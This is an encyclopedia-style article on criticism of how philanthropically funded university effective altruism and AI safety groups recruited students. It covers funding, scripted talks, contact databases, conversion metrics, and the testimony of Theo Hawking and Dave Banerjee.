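# Criticism of how philanthropically funded university effective altruism and AI safety groups recruited students

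## University effective altruism and AI safety groups, and who paid for them

University effective altruism groups are student societies that introduce members to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the ways to do the most good with given resources. University AI safety groups are student societies that teach and work on ways to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Both kinds grew quickly in 2021 and 2022, and many received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

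From the spring of 2022, students and group organizers, who were usually students themselves, publicly complained about how the groups recruited members. They objected to the pay that some student leaders received, to scripted conversations with newcomers, and to how quickly groups steered people towards AI risk. They also complained of weak epistemic norms, or poor habits in how the groups treated objections, weighed evidence and deferred to authority.

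### Effective altruism, longtermism and AI risk

Effective Altruism Illinois, the group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, meets on Sundays to discuss topics such as global health, poverty and long-term global challenges. Much student volunteering starts from a chosen cause, but effective altruists first compare problems to decide which one most deserves work or money, a step they call cause prioritization.

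In its early years, the effective altruism movement often focused on global poverty. According to a Washington Post story that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted in July 2023, effective altruists at first urged top graduates in rich countries to take high-paying jobs and give to causes such as mosquito nets, but over time AI became a higher priority and poverty a lower one. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, contributed to AI's rise. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so on this view even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction can outweigh a large benefit to people now living.

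The worry about AI is that companies are trying to build systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, but nobody yet has a reliable method for making such systems pursue the aims their makers intend (the alignment problem). A very capable system with the wrong aim, even a trivial one, might gather resources and resist correction to reach that aim, and people could permanently lose control. A person can share this worry without being a longtermist. Bergal and Zabel, two grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, wrote in August 2022 that many people already think extinction would be extremely bad and worth preventing if it were plausible within a century or so, "no fancy philosophy needed". Critics such as Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, say the whole subject distracts from harms that AI already causes.

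### Why funders turned to students

By early 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff thought they had more money for this work than people to do it. Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, argued that the time of committed longtermists was scarcer than funds. *Open Phil's longtermist EA movement-building team is hiring* estimated that between 2,000 and 3,000 people in the world would describe themselves as significantly engaged with effective altruism, and added that the number "should be far larger".

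Students were an obvious group to recruit because they can change direction more easily than people with established careers. Open Philanthropy had also surveyed people about what led them to their current work, and a fairly large fraction of those on the projects it valued most gave a lot of credit to a group they had belonged to at university. By Bergal and Zabel's figures, respondents gave EA groups 6 to 7 percent of all the credit they assigned to EA and related sources, and two thirds to three quarters of that went to student groups, or about 4 to 5 percent of the total. That modest share may still be a good return on a cheap activity. But research that starts with people who ended up in the work the funder favoured cannot show whether the groups helped or harmed the students who left.

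The funder's reasoning also favoured strong commitment over numbers. McCurdy worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that advises, trains and partly funds university EA groups. In *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* (2022), McCurdy told organizers that a person who dedicates a career to a carefully chosen problem is likely to have "orders of magnitude more impact" than one who only redirects some donations. CEA called strongly committed people highly engaged EAs, or HEAs, and used HEAs as a measure of a group's success.

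### A newcomer's path around 2022

First-year students usually met the group at the start of term, through a mailing list or at a stall with posters, free books and free food. Stalls were set up at the official activities fair or on a busy path between classes. A Stanford organizer, writing during the pandemic in *The importance of optimizing the first few weeks of uni*, thought the two months around the start of term mattered more for outreach than the rest of the year combined, because new students have free time and tend to stay with whatever they join first. The organizer's model was Stanford's a cappella groups, which auditioned singers in the first week and so secured six or more hours a week from them before other clubs could recruit them. At MIT, two days of stalls outside the fair brought in about 40 email addresses an hour. Organizers also sent mass emails, in some cases to most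 of the students at a university.

The stall was a means to something else. CEA's guide to *Tabling* gives its overarching purpose as sign-ups for introductory programmes.

Next, or sometimes first, an organizer met privately with a newcomer for a "one-to-one" about the newcomer's interests, values and career plans. The Stanford organizer said that a few after-dinner talks of four to six hours had persuaded one group member to take EA ideas and building student groups much more seriously. McCurdy recommended "lots of 1-1s" with the people who wanted to act on the ideas.

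The main course was the introductory fellowship, a discussion course for newcomers that, despite its name, paid participants nothing. *Your first event*, a guide for new groups, puts its usual length at about eight weekly meetings and gives a practical reason for the format, which is that one burst of advertising fills two months of meetings. AI safety groups ran their own versions. At Stanford, the group's seminar counted for course credit, and student leaders could use a ready-made curriculum, AI Safety Fundamentals, which an OpenAI employee had developed.

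Students who stayed interested might then go to a conference or a retreat. At conferences they had one-to-one meetings with people already working in the field, including donors. A retreat is a residential event of several days, often with travel and lodging paid. It can be simple to arrange, and the Stanford organizer's instructions begin with booking an Airbnb and inviting everyone the host wants to come. The organizer had seen several students change their career plans after retreats, and had applied for an organizing grant after attending one.

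After that, some students took internships, and others joined research programmes that pair beginners with experienced researchers. One of these, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), still runs. Kairos, the organization that now manages it, asks participants for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months. Other students became organizers and recruited the next year's students. In one case from the Stanford account, a mass email led to a one-to-one meeting, then a retreat, then an application for a grant to run the student's own EA group. A few made a career of organizing. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* includes a recent Columbia graduate who had run the university's EA group and then moved to building up the field of AI safety.

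These guides describe the route organizers hoped newcomers would take, but many dropped out along the way. McCurdy told new organizers to accept this and not to chase people who had drifted away.

### The organizations behind the groups

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) became the main funder in 2022 through its University Organizer Fellowship. The programme paid organizers a stipend for their time and gave separate grants for group expenses such as food, posters and room hire. Groups on effective altruism, longtermism, rationality, forecasting and AI safety could apply from any university in the world. According to Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* page, the total for 2022 to 2024 was about $6.8 million. Bergal and Zabel said the foundation would provide only money, and it referred organizers elsewhere for mentoring and retreats.

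Much of that support came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Its University Group Accelerator Program took on new groups and trained their leaders. At the program's kickoff session, staff gave the advice that McCurdy later wrote up. CEA had also paid organizers at a set of "focus universities", but in 2022 it announced that it would stop and refer those applicants to Open Philanthropy. In a CEA survey, organizers at those universities had valued other organizations' help slightly more than CEA's.

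The EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the movement, also funded student groups, but it stopped most of these grants in August 2022. Its managers explained in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* (2022) that they were short of staff time and that a funder able to think harder about strategy would do better. They had been approving just under 85 percent of university applications, against about 68 percent at Open Philanthropy, and they thought a stricter standard was probably right. They also admitted that with more of the decisions in one place, errors were more likely to go in the same direction.

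The Global Challenges Project ran three-day, expenses-paid student workshops on reducing existential risks (dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects). Open Philanthropy gave it $687,589 for work that included a summer programme for group leaders and a mentorship scheme. McCurdy also took much of the wording of CEA's kickoff advice from one of the project's presentations.

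CEA set up Kairos in 2024 to support AI safety groups, then spun it off as an independent organization. *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) announced it that October. Kairos first gave organizers mentors, and later money.

Around 2022, a student organizer could turn to several formally separate but closely linked organizations. Open Philanthropy had long funded CEA, the Infrastructure Fund and Open Philanthropy both funded the Global Challenges Project, and the organizations referred applicants to one another.

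### How an EA group differs from an AI safety group

EA groups ask how to do the most good and are supposed to leave the answer open, so a member might end up working on malaria, factory farming or AI. AI safety groups have already chosen AI, and students know this when they join. A complaint about being hurried towards AI risk therefore applies most directly to EA groups, because their newcomers had been offered an open question.

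Open Philanthropy wanted both effective altruism (EA) groups and AI safety groups. Bergal and Zabel reasoned that most people then working on longtermist projects had come to them through EA-style philosophy, and kept building that route because they knew it. They thought someone new to the evidence about AI would probably find this a strange way to recruit, and would instead talk about AI to the people best placed to work on it. Separate AI safety groups might attract students who were not drawn to EA. A group tied to the well-paid technology sector would also look less awkward paying its organizers well than one whose members talk about the best use of money.

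University AI safety groups were never fully separate from effective altruism (EA) groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA seeks co-founder for AI safety group support spin-off* (2024) describes AI safety groups as "not inherently linked to EA" but primarily modelled on EA groups. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped to start Stanford's AI safety group in 2022, had previously belonged to the university's EA club. When he advertised the new group's seminar to Stanford's student mailing lists that September, he did not mention effective altruism or longtermism.

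Organizers were unsure whether to run EA groups or AI safety groups. *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS*, a 2023 post for organizers who already thought AI safety might be the most important problem, lists considerations for each. EA groups had lasted longer and had a record of producing careful thinkers, some of whom went into AI safety anyway. AI safety groups needed leaders with real technical knowledge, and good habits of reasoning were "less naturally baked" into them. The post also warns that building an EA group to convince people to enter particular careers is generally bad.

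### From growth to complaint and reform, 2021 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's movement-building team directed about $60 million in 2021, more than double the year before, and its *Longtermist EA movement-building team* page lists campus outreach among its newer projects. Over roughly the same period, demand for CEA's basic services at its focus universities more than tripled. In the second half of 2021, CEA staff evaluated over 50 funding applications and hosted 125 people at retreats. The accelerator programme supported 32 groups over the following months, and 97 universities applied when CEA next opened applications, in the summer of 2022.

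AI safety groups were also forming. Students founded the Harvard AI Safety Team in spring 2022, and a year later The Harvard Crimson reported that it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 other students in its fellowship.

The first public complaints appeared that same spring, including an essay on the movement's online forum called *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*. By July, CEA's McCurdy had listed the essay among the posts that influenced or prompted her own, which warned organizers against aggressive marketing and "sales funnel" tactics. The growth continued, and by August Open Philanthropy had evaluated 78 organizers for its new fellowship and offered funding to 47 of them.

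The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and the scandal damaged the movement's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and student interest in AI rose. By the summer of 2023, AI safety groups had started on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe.

A second wave of criticism began that July with the Washington Post story. In August, an organizer published *University EA Groups Need Fixing* on the forum, complaining that very little cause prioritization seemed to be happening in their own group.

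The funding arrangements changed from the end of 2024. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that CEA would resume funding EA groups and that Open Philanthropy would stop offering stipends to undergraduates. In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Kairos (2026) has since reported a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving for all its programmes. Kairos has taken over the Global Challenges Project's workshops and now supports more than 100 student organizers a semester, up from 15 when it began.

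## Insider testimony from 2022: scripts, contact records and counting converts

Theo Hawking had followed effective altruism for years before university, but he still avoided the student group there. His essay *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, posted on the movement's forum in May 2022, explained why and argued that student groups were driving away the people the movement most needed. "Community building" is the movement's term for recruiting members and keeping them involved. Dozens of organizers and outsiders replied. Their comments are as useful as the essay, because many commenters ran groups and some disagreed with him.

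### Five people who did not join

Hawking's local group advertised walks with a committee member, who would talk about effective altruism and give career advice. Every student society was trying to seem friendly, but this one seemed to him to try too hard, and it reminded him of religious groups. When he asked around, some people told him confidently that effective altruism was an organization that wanted to trick him into signing away his future income, so he stayed away. Older effective altruists who reasoned carefully and never tried to convert him later changed his mind.

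Hawking also described four friends. One went to an introductory talk, liked the ideas, and now works in a career rated very highly by the advice organization 80,000 Hours. She never joined because she felt that nobody could be only partly involved. Another took the introductory fellowship at a different university, where the organizers invited criticism in the first session. When he offered some, they thanked him but gave no answer that satisfied him, and later sessions built on the claims he doubted. A third friend, who works on Bayesian statistics, calls the movement a cult, though as far as Hawking knew he had never been to one of its events. The fourth was starting a career in a field that effective altruists support. She cared about present-day problems and had never heard of an event in her area, although many effective altruists lived in her city.

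A commenter who had started Yale's group in 2014 thought the first friend already had the qualities that mattered most, so the talk may have worked on her. The third friend had probably never met an organizer, so his case shows only the movement's reputation among his fellow students. The second friend's story is more useful because it describes what organizers did in one discussion. By Hawking's account, none of the five stayed away because of a script or a database. He based his complaints about those practices on what he had seen of organizing and how his friends reacted to it.

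### Introductions from a script

Some organizers introduced newcomers to effective altruism by reading from a script. Hawking thought people would be less willing to listen if they knew the script was written to win as many converts as possible. One of his friends said he would "run far" from almost any group that recruited him with someone else's words, even if its beliefs were harmless. Hawking was struck that many organizers did not expect anyone to mind.

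One reader did not recognize the practice and asked for an example, and someone replied with two. The Global Challenges Project offered a ready-to-use transcript of an introductory talk, and a resource site for EA groups had slides with a suggested script. Both encouraged speakers to adapt the text. The person who replied doubted that many speakers would, or that adapting it would fool an audience.

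Kuhan Jeyapragasan's *Intro to Effective Altruism Presentation Script (~35 Min Version)* is undated but refers to "the current pandemic". It gives the words for nearly 60 slides, with directions for when to pause. The speaker begins with a life-changing book and a personal story, then compares two ways to spend $500. The money could scan about two people for lung cancer and give each about ten more days of life on average, or protect around 100 children from malaria for three years. Next, the audience guesses which of five schemes did most for school attendance in rural Kenya. The speaker then explains how to compare problems by their size, how neglected they are and how easily people can solve them. Longtermism first comes up at slide 38, after climate change and farmed animals. The talk ends with careers, donations and ways to get involved.

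The script uses bold type for passages that the next speaker should probably replace, including Jeyapragasan's account of severe teenage depression and of coming to terms with sexual orientation and gender identity. A student who learned that the template includes a place for such a story might well feel the distrust that Hawking's friend described. The arguments are broader than a pitch for AI safety, and the script recommends small conversations over mass publicity so that people can ask questions. It also tells listeners that neglected causes often look weird, so a strange idea may deserve special attention. This is a reasonable point, but it also gives doubtful listeners a reason to discount their doubts.

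Templates like this were easy to find. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, provides a standard talk with the script in the presenter's notes (*How to run an introduction presentation event*). The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has written sample pitches for students who run stalls. In *For Effective Altruism University Group Tabling*, CEA staff ask for "accurate pitches not necessarily convincing pitches" and warn students against "just parroting" the examples. CEA's *What’s the point of the Introduction to Effective Altruism Program?* similarly encourages discussion leaders to adapt the material to their participants. These guides are undated, so the cautions may have come after the complaints. The templates show that the supporting organizations expected students to want prepared talks, but not how many students read one out word for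 word, which nobody in the discussion had counted.

Other movements also use scripts. The climate campaign Extinction Rebellion, in *Welcome to XR Resources For Speakers*, gives its local groups the text of a national talk and asks speakers to check back for updates. A commenter on *Bad Omens* who had organized communities for about five years and had run recruitment for a sorority said that scripted one-to-ones, contact databases and early leadership roles were standard practice. The commenter thought EA groups had borrowed proven methods and used them badly. This makes the scripts look less sinister, but it does not show whether they put off independent-minded students in particular.

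Scripts help beginners most, and many organizers were beginners. CEA's accelerator programme required only one organizer in a new group to have spent at least 25 hours on EA ideas, and an introductory fellowship would meet that requirement. A staff member replied that this was a minimum and that the programme screened applicants further. But a person can learn to deliver a talk in 25 hours without learning to answer questions about it. One commenter could think of few worse signals to a bright student than an introducer who could not answer an objection the student had just thought of. The commenter added that stopping to look up the answer in the script might be worse.

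### Details in a database

After a one-to-one meeting, some organizers entered what the student had told them into a customer relationship management (CRM) system, the kind of database sales teams use to track prospects. Hawking objected that they did this without asking. He wrote that organizers were surprised to hear that a student might be unhappy to find out.

The replies gave practical reasons for keeping records, such as that student leaders graduate and the next committee needs to know who the members are. One commenter first thought that any such group should have a database, then remembered that the leaders of their own old student group had kept none, and that the commenter might have been "a bit creeped out" if they had. After more thought, the commenter again supported records, at least for groups with a cause to promote. A former sorority recruiter said that sororities kept the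 same information and called it a "Potential New Member Sheet".

That recruiter now worked with a group, unconnected to EA, whose members discussed sensitive subjects. Its organizers asked each person for permission to take notes and explained that the notes would help them introduce people with similar interests. Another commenter suggested telling members what the record was for and offering to delete it on request. Hawking's objection was to secrecy, so either practice would address it while still letting a group keep its contacts.

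One reader thought secret records were "borderline illegal" in Europe. Another replied that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets organizations hold some personal data if they have a legitimate interest in it. The first reader then acknowledged having only a lay understanding of the law.

### How a count of converts could lose the sceptics

Hawking's larger argument concerned the aim behind these practices. He noted that far more people applied for jobs at EA organizations than could get them, yet the movement's leaders still said they lacked talent. When the leaders ranked the kinds of people they needed, experts in government and policy came first, followed by managers and people able to work out what matters most. Technical AI expertise came sixth. A commenter pointed out that the ranking was nearly three years old by then. Hawking suspected that student groups were filtering out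 some of the kinds of people the leaders said they needed.

In Hawking's account, the filter arises because organizers can easily recognize a strongly committed student, whom CEA would count as a highly engaged EA (HEA). They have much more trouble telling whether a student who joins the civil service with a few good ideas will use them ten years later. Hawking agreed that the focus on commitment made sense in AI safety, where one person who works on the problem may be worth more than a hundred researchers who find it mildly important. He was less sure about government, where a hundred civil servants who had thought seriously about the ideas and knew whom to call might be worth more than one committed effective altruist, even though only the committed one would be counted.

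Hawking cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He thought the leaders who wanted more HEAs had in mind a larger movement that also reasoned well and worked together. By the time the plan reached first- and second-year students, some of whom had known about effective altruism for less than ten months, it had been reduced to an instruction to make other people enthusiastic and finish the year with more HEAs. Students could follow that instruction in good faith and still miss most of what the leaders wanted.

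Hawking imagined two newcomers at the first session of an introductory fellowship. Alice has argued with communists, the far right and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and she expects anyone with a new worldview to have arguments she cannot answer on the spot. When she disputes some of the assumptions, the organizers thank her and carry on as before, and she leaves unimpressed. Bob has arrived at university without much direction and would quite like someone to tell him what to do. The arguments amaze him. He does not know how he would tell if they were wrong, and he partly wants them to be right because they offer him important work and a close group of friends.

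An organizer with one free hour can spend it discussing Alice's objections to the moral premises or helping Bob start recruiting. Bob is much more likely to become an HEA that year. Hawking allowed that choosing Bob may even be right in a single case, but he thought that if every group made the same choice, the movement would gradually have more people like Bob and fewer like Alice.

Growth would speed this up. Hawking imagined a recruitment method that wins ten HEAs a year, two of whom go on to use the same method. If each organizer works for one year and then stops, one organizer becomes two, then four, then eight, and the yearly intake rises from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. After four years the method has recruited 150 people, just over half of them in the latest year. A slower method that takes more care with sceptics would soon account for only a small share of new members, even if it worked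 as well as before. Newcomers recruited by the faster method would also learn mostly from other newcomers.

Organizers would struggle to notice any of this. A student who leaves after the first talk rarely explains why, and may give a polite excuse if asked, while one who hears from friends that the group is a cult never comes. Hawking asked readers whether things would look any different if student groups really were turning away the people they needed. He thought they might look much the same, and he took this as a reason to investigate. For the same reason, an organizer's impression that the group is doing well is only weak evidence against his concern, and a lack of complaints does not support it either.

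### A metric, or too little time?

James, who worked at the Global Challenges Project, agreed with Hawking's advice but doubted his explanation. Most of the group leaders he knew had a lot of university work and only a few hours a week for the group, so they talked to people who already agreed with them, which was easier than patiently working through objections. He called CEA's HEA measure "kinda vague" and had not met organizers who were trying hard to raise it. In his experience, most groups were small, somewhat chaotic and "not very good at optimising for anything in particular". He concluded that groups needed more resources so organizers would have time for people like Alice. But he added that it would be "super bad" if funders really were pressing leaders to produce HEAs.

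Alice would leave under either explanation, so her leaving doesn't show which is right. The explanations differ on what would happen if the group had more money. If James is right, an organizer with ten more hours a week would spend some of them with sceptics, but if Hawking is right, the organizer would use them to find more people like Bob. James's impression carries some weight because he knew many organizers, but he also worked for an organization whose purpose was to give groups more support.

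Other replies partly supported each of them. One commenter had recently talked to organizers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania, and found that most knew commitment was different from ability. They tended to describe their goals as good research, jobs and new projects. The founder of Yale's group, who had seen discussions of more than 100 candidates for EA jobs and grants, said that how a person thought usually mattered much more than loyalty to the movement. Another reader asked whether this held for people hired to build groups. In about five cases the reader knew of, friendliness, productivity and familiarity with EA had seemed to matter more. The Yale founder partly agreed. Five cases is a small sample, but they concern the people who meet newcomers first, and Hawking's argument depends on those people.

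In *Framing Outreach*, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) write that they would prefer a small group of students dedicated to EA principles over hundreds with a vague idea of them. McCurdy, who warned new organizers against sales tactics, also told them to focus on their most engaged members. An organizer who followed all of this advice could still lose Alice, who has not rejected the ideas but is not among the most engaged after one unsatisfying session.

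Pressure from above may not be necessary either. One organizer admitted to Hawking that if some series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make them. This was one person's hypothetical answer, but an organizer who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to persuade people, whether or not anyone counts converts.

### Recruits who learned to recruit

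In 2022, an assistant manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, writing in a personal capacity, also complained that university organizers spent so much time on marketing that they neglected to learn about the problems they wanted others to solve. She thought the most capable members became organizers and their recruits copied them. A new member might therefore learn to pitch effective altruism before learning much about it, which she wrote could make a group look like a "Ponzi scheme" on campus.

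She estimated that more than 60 percent of organizers spent over 70 to 80 percent of their EA time on marketing during a term, and thought the share should be under half for most people. The estimate came from informal conversations in which organizers did about five minutes of rough arithmetic, and she said she was not confident in it. She defined marketing very broadly, counting running fellowships and booking rooms as well as emails and posters. A commenter objected that nobody finds a group pushy because it organizes a discussion course. Her figures suggest that chores filled much of an organizer's week, but they are weaker evidence of how much time went to persuasion.

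She suggested that organizers do what would help their own development and invite others to join them, for example in reading research reports, practising forecasting or working through a problem. Several readers worried about the effect on new groups, which have nobody to study with until someone recruits them. A newcomer might also attend a technical session, understand none of it and never return. Another reader argued that students who are good at outreach often achieve more through it than in their later jobs, and proposed that two or three people in each group specialize in it. CEA's *Framing Outreach* guide is closer to her view, advising the top organizers to spend more time building skills than doing outreach.

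The habit she described would make Hawking's compounding problem worse, because his faster method spreads only if recruits start recruiting others. Jeyapragasan's script includes a version of the reasoning that could lead them to do so. The speaker says that a person has about 80,000 working hours in which to do good, but that by inspiring others, "we can multiply our impact".

### Free books and the word "cult"

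A Cambridge organizer who had been building groups since 2015 told Hawking that he heard the word "cult" all the time. At one freshers' fair, volunteers for an affiliated group, whose table was just past the EA table, overheard about ten groups of three people saying they thought EA was a cult. Probably 2,000 to 3,000 people came through, so the organizer put the share at 1 to 2 percent, though thirty people would be 1 to 1.5 percent.

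The true share of people with this impression could easily have been higher, because the volunteers could hear only some of the conversations near them and many people at the fair may never have looked at the EA table. If 300 people had stopped there, the same 30 would be a tenth of them. The 30 people also held fewer than 30 independent opinions, since in a group of three, one person may say "cult" while the other two listen. For comparison, no one listened for what students said about the Christian societies or the political parties. The organizer also recalled that many of the students seemed to have come across EA before, so their opinion may not have come from the table. The numbers support the claim that Cambridge students were using the word and passing it on to friends, but they don't show how common the view was or whether the group lost anyone who would otherwise have joined.

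The Cambridge organizer asked a few acquaintances outside the movement about the impression, and some mentioned free books. Groups gave books away generously, often ones by longstanding members of the movement, so they could feel like doctrine. In 2018, a former EA London worker had heard them compared to free Bibles. Others thought this concern was overdone. One recent student owned more than 50 free books from campus events, including works by Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill, and did not find EA unusual. A newcomer in their late thirties listed the books among the best parts of their introduction. A third commenter suggested that the problem was books that claim to tell readers what really matters. Lending them might help, because people are expected to read a borrowed book and return it. Meetups in Boston already lent books.

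A mid-career scientist who was new to the forum doubted that the books were the real cause. She suspected that the sameness of the members bothered people more, and that they named the books because those were easy to point to. The heavy focus on young students also struck her as "a bit predatory". Another reply warned that when recruiters say students can still change direction, an outsider may hear that students are easier to manipulate.

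One organizer argued that some of the suspicion was accurate, because people who received free books and career advice inferred that the group wanted a lot in return, and it often did. Any honest presentation of such demanding ideas would alienate some people. This seems right, but it applies better to Hawking's first friend, who understood the demand and declined it, than to the second, who had raised an objection and was still waiting for an answer.

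### What anecdotes can support

Several readers accepted that Hawking had described real experiences but doubted how far they generalized. One was reluctant to learn much from a few 18-year-olds who decided at a fair that EA was a cult, and wanted to hear from capable people who had thought about the movement and rejected it. The same reader called Alice and Bob "the merest speculation", arguing that it would be just as easy to invent Cindy, a sceptic who finds EA attractive, and Dennis, a follower who wanders off to another table.

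The two characters illustrate how a group might lose its critics, but they are not evidence that any group has. Hawking called this part of the essay "a bit more speculative" and wrote that he could not yet say with confidence that the movement's reasoning was getting worse.

*Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena*, a forum post from December 2022, gives the claim that EA community building selects for uncritical people as one example of a theory that many in the movement believed because it sounded right and matched a few observations. The post argues that economists once had better grounds for expecting a minimum wage to raise unemployment, and that large datasets later proved them wrong. In the comments, an organizer with two years' experience said that the people who got involved at university were curious and good at critical thinking. He wanted someone to measure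 whether new members of groups that recruit in the way Hawking disliked are less critical than comparable students.

The commenter who replied based her view on time spent with student organizers. Some had told her that the goal of a first conversation was to get the person to another event, so she should avoid open disagreement even at some cost to good reasoning. They trusted that newcomers would learn to care about careful thought later. She had seen no evidence for this beyond the intuitions of fairly new organizers. She also had friends who agreed with EA ideas but avoided their local group because it seemed to be trying to make "EA bots".

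Her best point was that the demand for evidence applies to both sides. If most social interventions have little or no effect, a sceptic should also doubt that fellowships and retreats do much good. The organizer did not mention animal welfare when he first talked to people about EA, because no other subject put off so many of them. He could see that this brought more people to events, but, like Hawking, he was relying on intuition when he guessed that it had almost no effect on what kind of people came. A later section discusses surveys that partly test these claims.

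### Hawking's remedies

Hawking wanted organizers to stop thinking in terms of producing HEAs, but he did not ask groups to give up on commitment or aim for broad, shallow appeal. He thought leaders should coach and monitor organizers with unusually large numbers of converts, as well as praise them, since a very high count might mean that the group was giving up something else to get it. He also suggested a "red team" to look for faults in the plans of CEA, Open Philanthropy and individual groups.

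For everyday decisions, his rule of thumb was that groups should avoid any practice many people would find creepy if they knew about it. The rule is easy to apply to secret notes, because a group that would be embarrassed to tell students about its database can ask for permission or stop. It is less clear for scripts and free books, which some students find creepy and others find normal. He also told organizers to ask a handful of friends outside the movement before trying anything new, because organizers are poor judges of what will seem creepy, as Hawking had complained. James strongly agreed with this part.

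Hawking also wanted groups to hold more events that presented ideas without trying to persuade, and to take care that friendship and respect did not depend on agreement. If students felt they had to call AI safety a big deal to belong, some would say it for that reason. He thought organizers should assume they were harder for newcomers to criticize than they realized, and should visibly reward anyone who did criticize them. To hear from people like Alice, he proposed offering pizza to students who had dropped out of the fellowship in exchange for their honest opinion of it. A commenter later reported that at least one recruiting effort had cited the essay internally as a description of what it could do by accident and should work hard to avoid.

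## Insider testimony from 2023: from introductory course to AI risk in three months

Dave Banerjee led the effective altruism group at Columbia University for a year, then resigned and stepped away from the movement. He explained why in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, published on 4 August 2023. The post is mostly about how students come to believe that AI is the most important problem in the world, though he also complains about how much he earned as president. Banerjee had taken the introductory course, taught it and urged other students on to the next stage, so he was partly criticizing his own work. He based his account on his experience at Columbia and on conversations with organizers at other selective American universities.

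### From a rumour to a retreat

As a first-year student, Banerjee heard a rumour that the group was a cult. This intrigued him, and a friend who was taking the course told him about it every week. In the spring, probably of 2022, he applied to the course himself. He loved it. The members talked about what he saw as the biggest ideas of the time, and they rejected what he called Columbia's "sellout culture".

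After the course, he asked the organizers how he could get more involved. They told him about EA Global, a large effective altruism conference in San Francisco, and a retreat for people building longtermist groups. Both accepted him. Three months after he first got involved, he was in California on a paid trip.

He had about thirty one-to-one meetings at the conference and felt welcome there, but he felt lost at the retreat. People kept discussing ideas he knew nothing about, and he nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". After each conversation he reminded himself not to change his beliefs too much. But almost everyone told him that AI safety mattered most, and he went home calling himself a longtermist who put AI safety first. Soon afterwards he became the group's president.

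Banerjee began to doubt this after several months. He reread some critics of the movement, including Hawking and *Doing EA Better*, and decided that he had been "duped". About ten anonymous members had finished that essay, which is more than 20,000 words long, soon after FTX collapsed. *Doing EA Better* argued that a community's beliefs depend less on how well each member reasons than on how varied the members are and how freely they can disagree. It said that effective altruists were much too alike, and that university recruitment drives deliberately sought more people of the same kind. It added that members who called someone "value-aligned" usually meant that the person accepted a whole package of views, including longtermism, hardly any of which followed from wanting to do good.

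He had also noticed that when he said he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, people approved and nobody asked him why. When he later said he might not be one, he had to explain himself.

Several commenters remembered the opposite, that senior people in the movement had pressed them to explain why they worried about AI and had thought less of them when they argued badly. One suggested that both happened, with students and group leaders letting a remark about AI risk pass in casual conversation but questioning a more unusual one, while experienced people in the San Francisco Bay Area asked for arguments. If so, newcomers met the least scrutiny in their own student group, where most of them formed their first opinions.

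### The course and its order

Columbia's course was the Arete Fellowship, a version of the introductory fellowship that Harvard College Effective Altruism created to help students do good more effectively and think critically about their career ambitions. By autumn 2021, students could take it at dozens of universities, according to Effective Altruism Duke's *Arete Fellowship Fall 2021* (2021). Columbia EA (2025) was still advertising an eight-week Arete Fellowship.

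Banerjee retold the eight-week course as an increasingly excited sales pitch. In this version, students discover an immense opportunity to do good in week one, learn that some charities are far better than others in week two, and empathize with animals in week three. Week four is "Doom!", which they should take more seriously than anything so far. In week five they learn to care about future beings, and anyone who finds this weird should take ideas more seriously. In week six they hear that AI is going to kill everyone and that they should work on it because 80,000 Hours says so. Week seven is for their own opinions, but the facilitator gives a short lecture to any student who criticizes effective altruism. In week eight the facilitator sends them to a conference, a retreat or the Bay Area.

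He said that he was exaggerating, but that this was close to how the course felt when a new and excited organizer taught it.

Banerjee's parody roughly matches the order and proportions of the real syllabus, and its exaggeration is in the tone. *Introductory Fellowship*, a page from the Williams College group, lists a first week on thinking carefully before spending time or money on others, a second on comparing the impact of different efforts, with global poverty as an example, and a third on whether animals' suffering should count. The fourth is called "Our final century?". In the comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, two organizers who disagreed about the course both described three weeks on longtermism and existential risk.

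The course's stated aims were more open. In *About this handbook*, Dalton (2022) introduced the readings as a set of principles and thinking tools, along with some arguments for working on particular problems. He wrote that effective altruists tend to favour dividing resources among several problems, partly because nobody can be sure which is best, but disagree about how to divide them. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, a syllabus for the course, opens with the same statement. According to a commenter, the guides for facilitators also advised helping the discussion along and letting participants reach their own views, so an organizer who lectured the doubters in week seven was ignoring that advice.

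Banerjee argued that such a course could still produce AI safety enthusiasts, mainly because of which students stay. A student who liked the weeks on charities and animals but dismissed longtermism may wrongly conclude that the group has no place for them. Those who return have accepted weeks four to six, perhaps because the facilitator was passionate about those subjects or they felt some social pressure. As this repeats, the group becomes what Banerjee called a "factory" for people who care about existential risk, even if nobody intends it.

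He then qualified this argument, saying he suspected that he was overestimating how much facilitators influence anyone, and that people became highly engaged mostly because they already saw the world much as effective altruists do. If so, the course mainly selects students who already share that outlook and changes few minds. This selection may even start before the first week, because Duke's advertisement described the coming century as "poised to be the most consequential yet", which would appeal to some students more than others.

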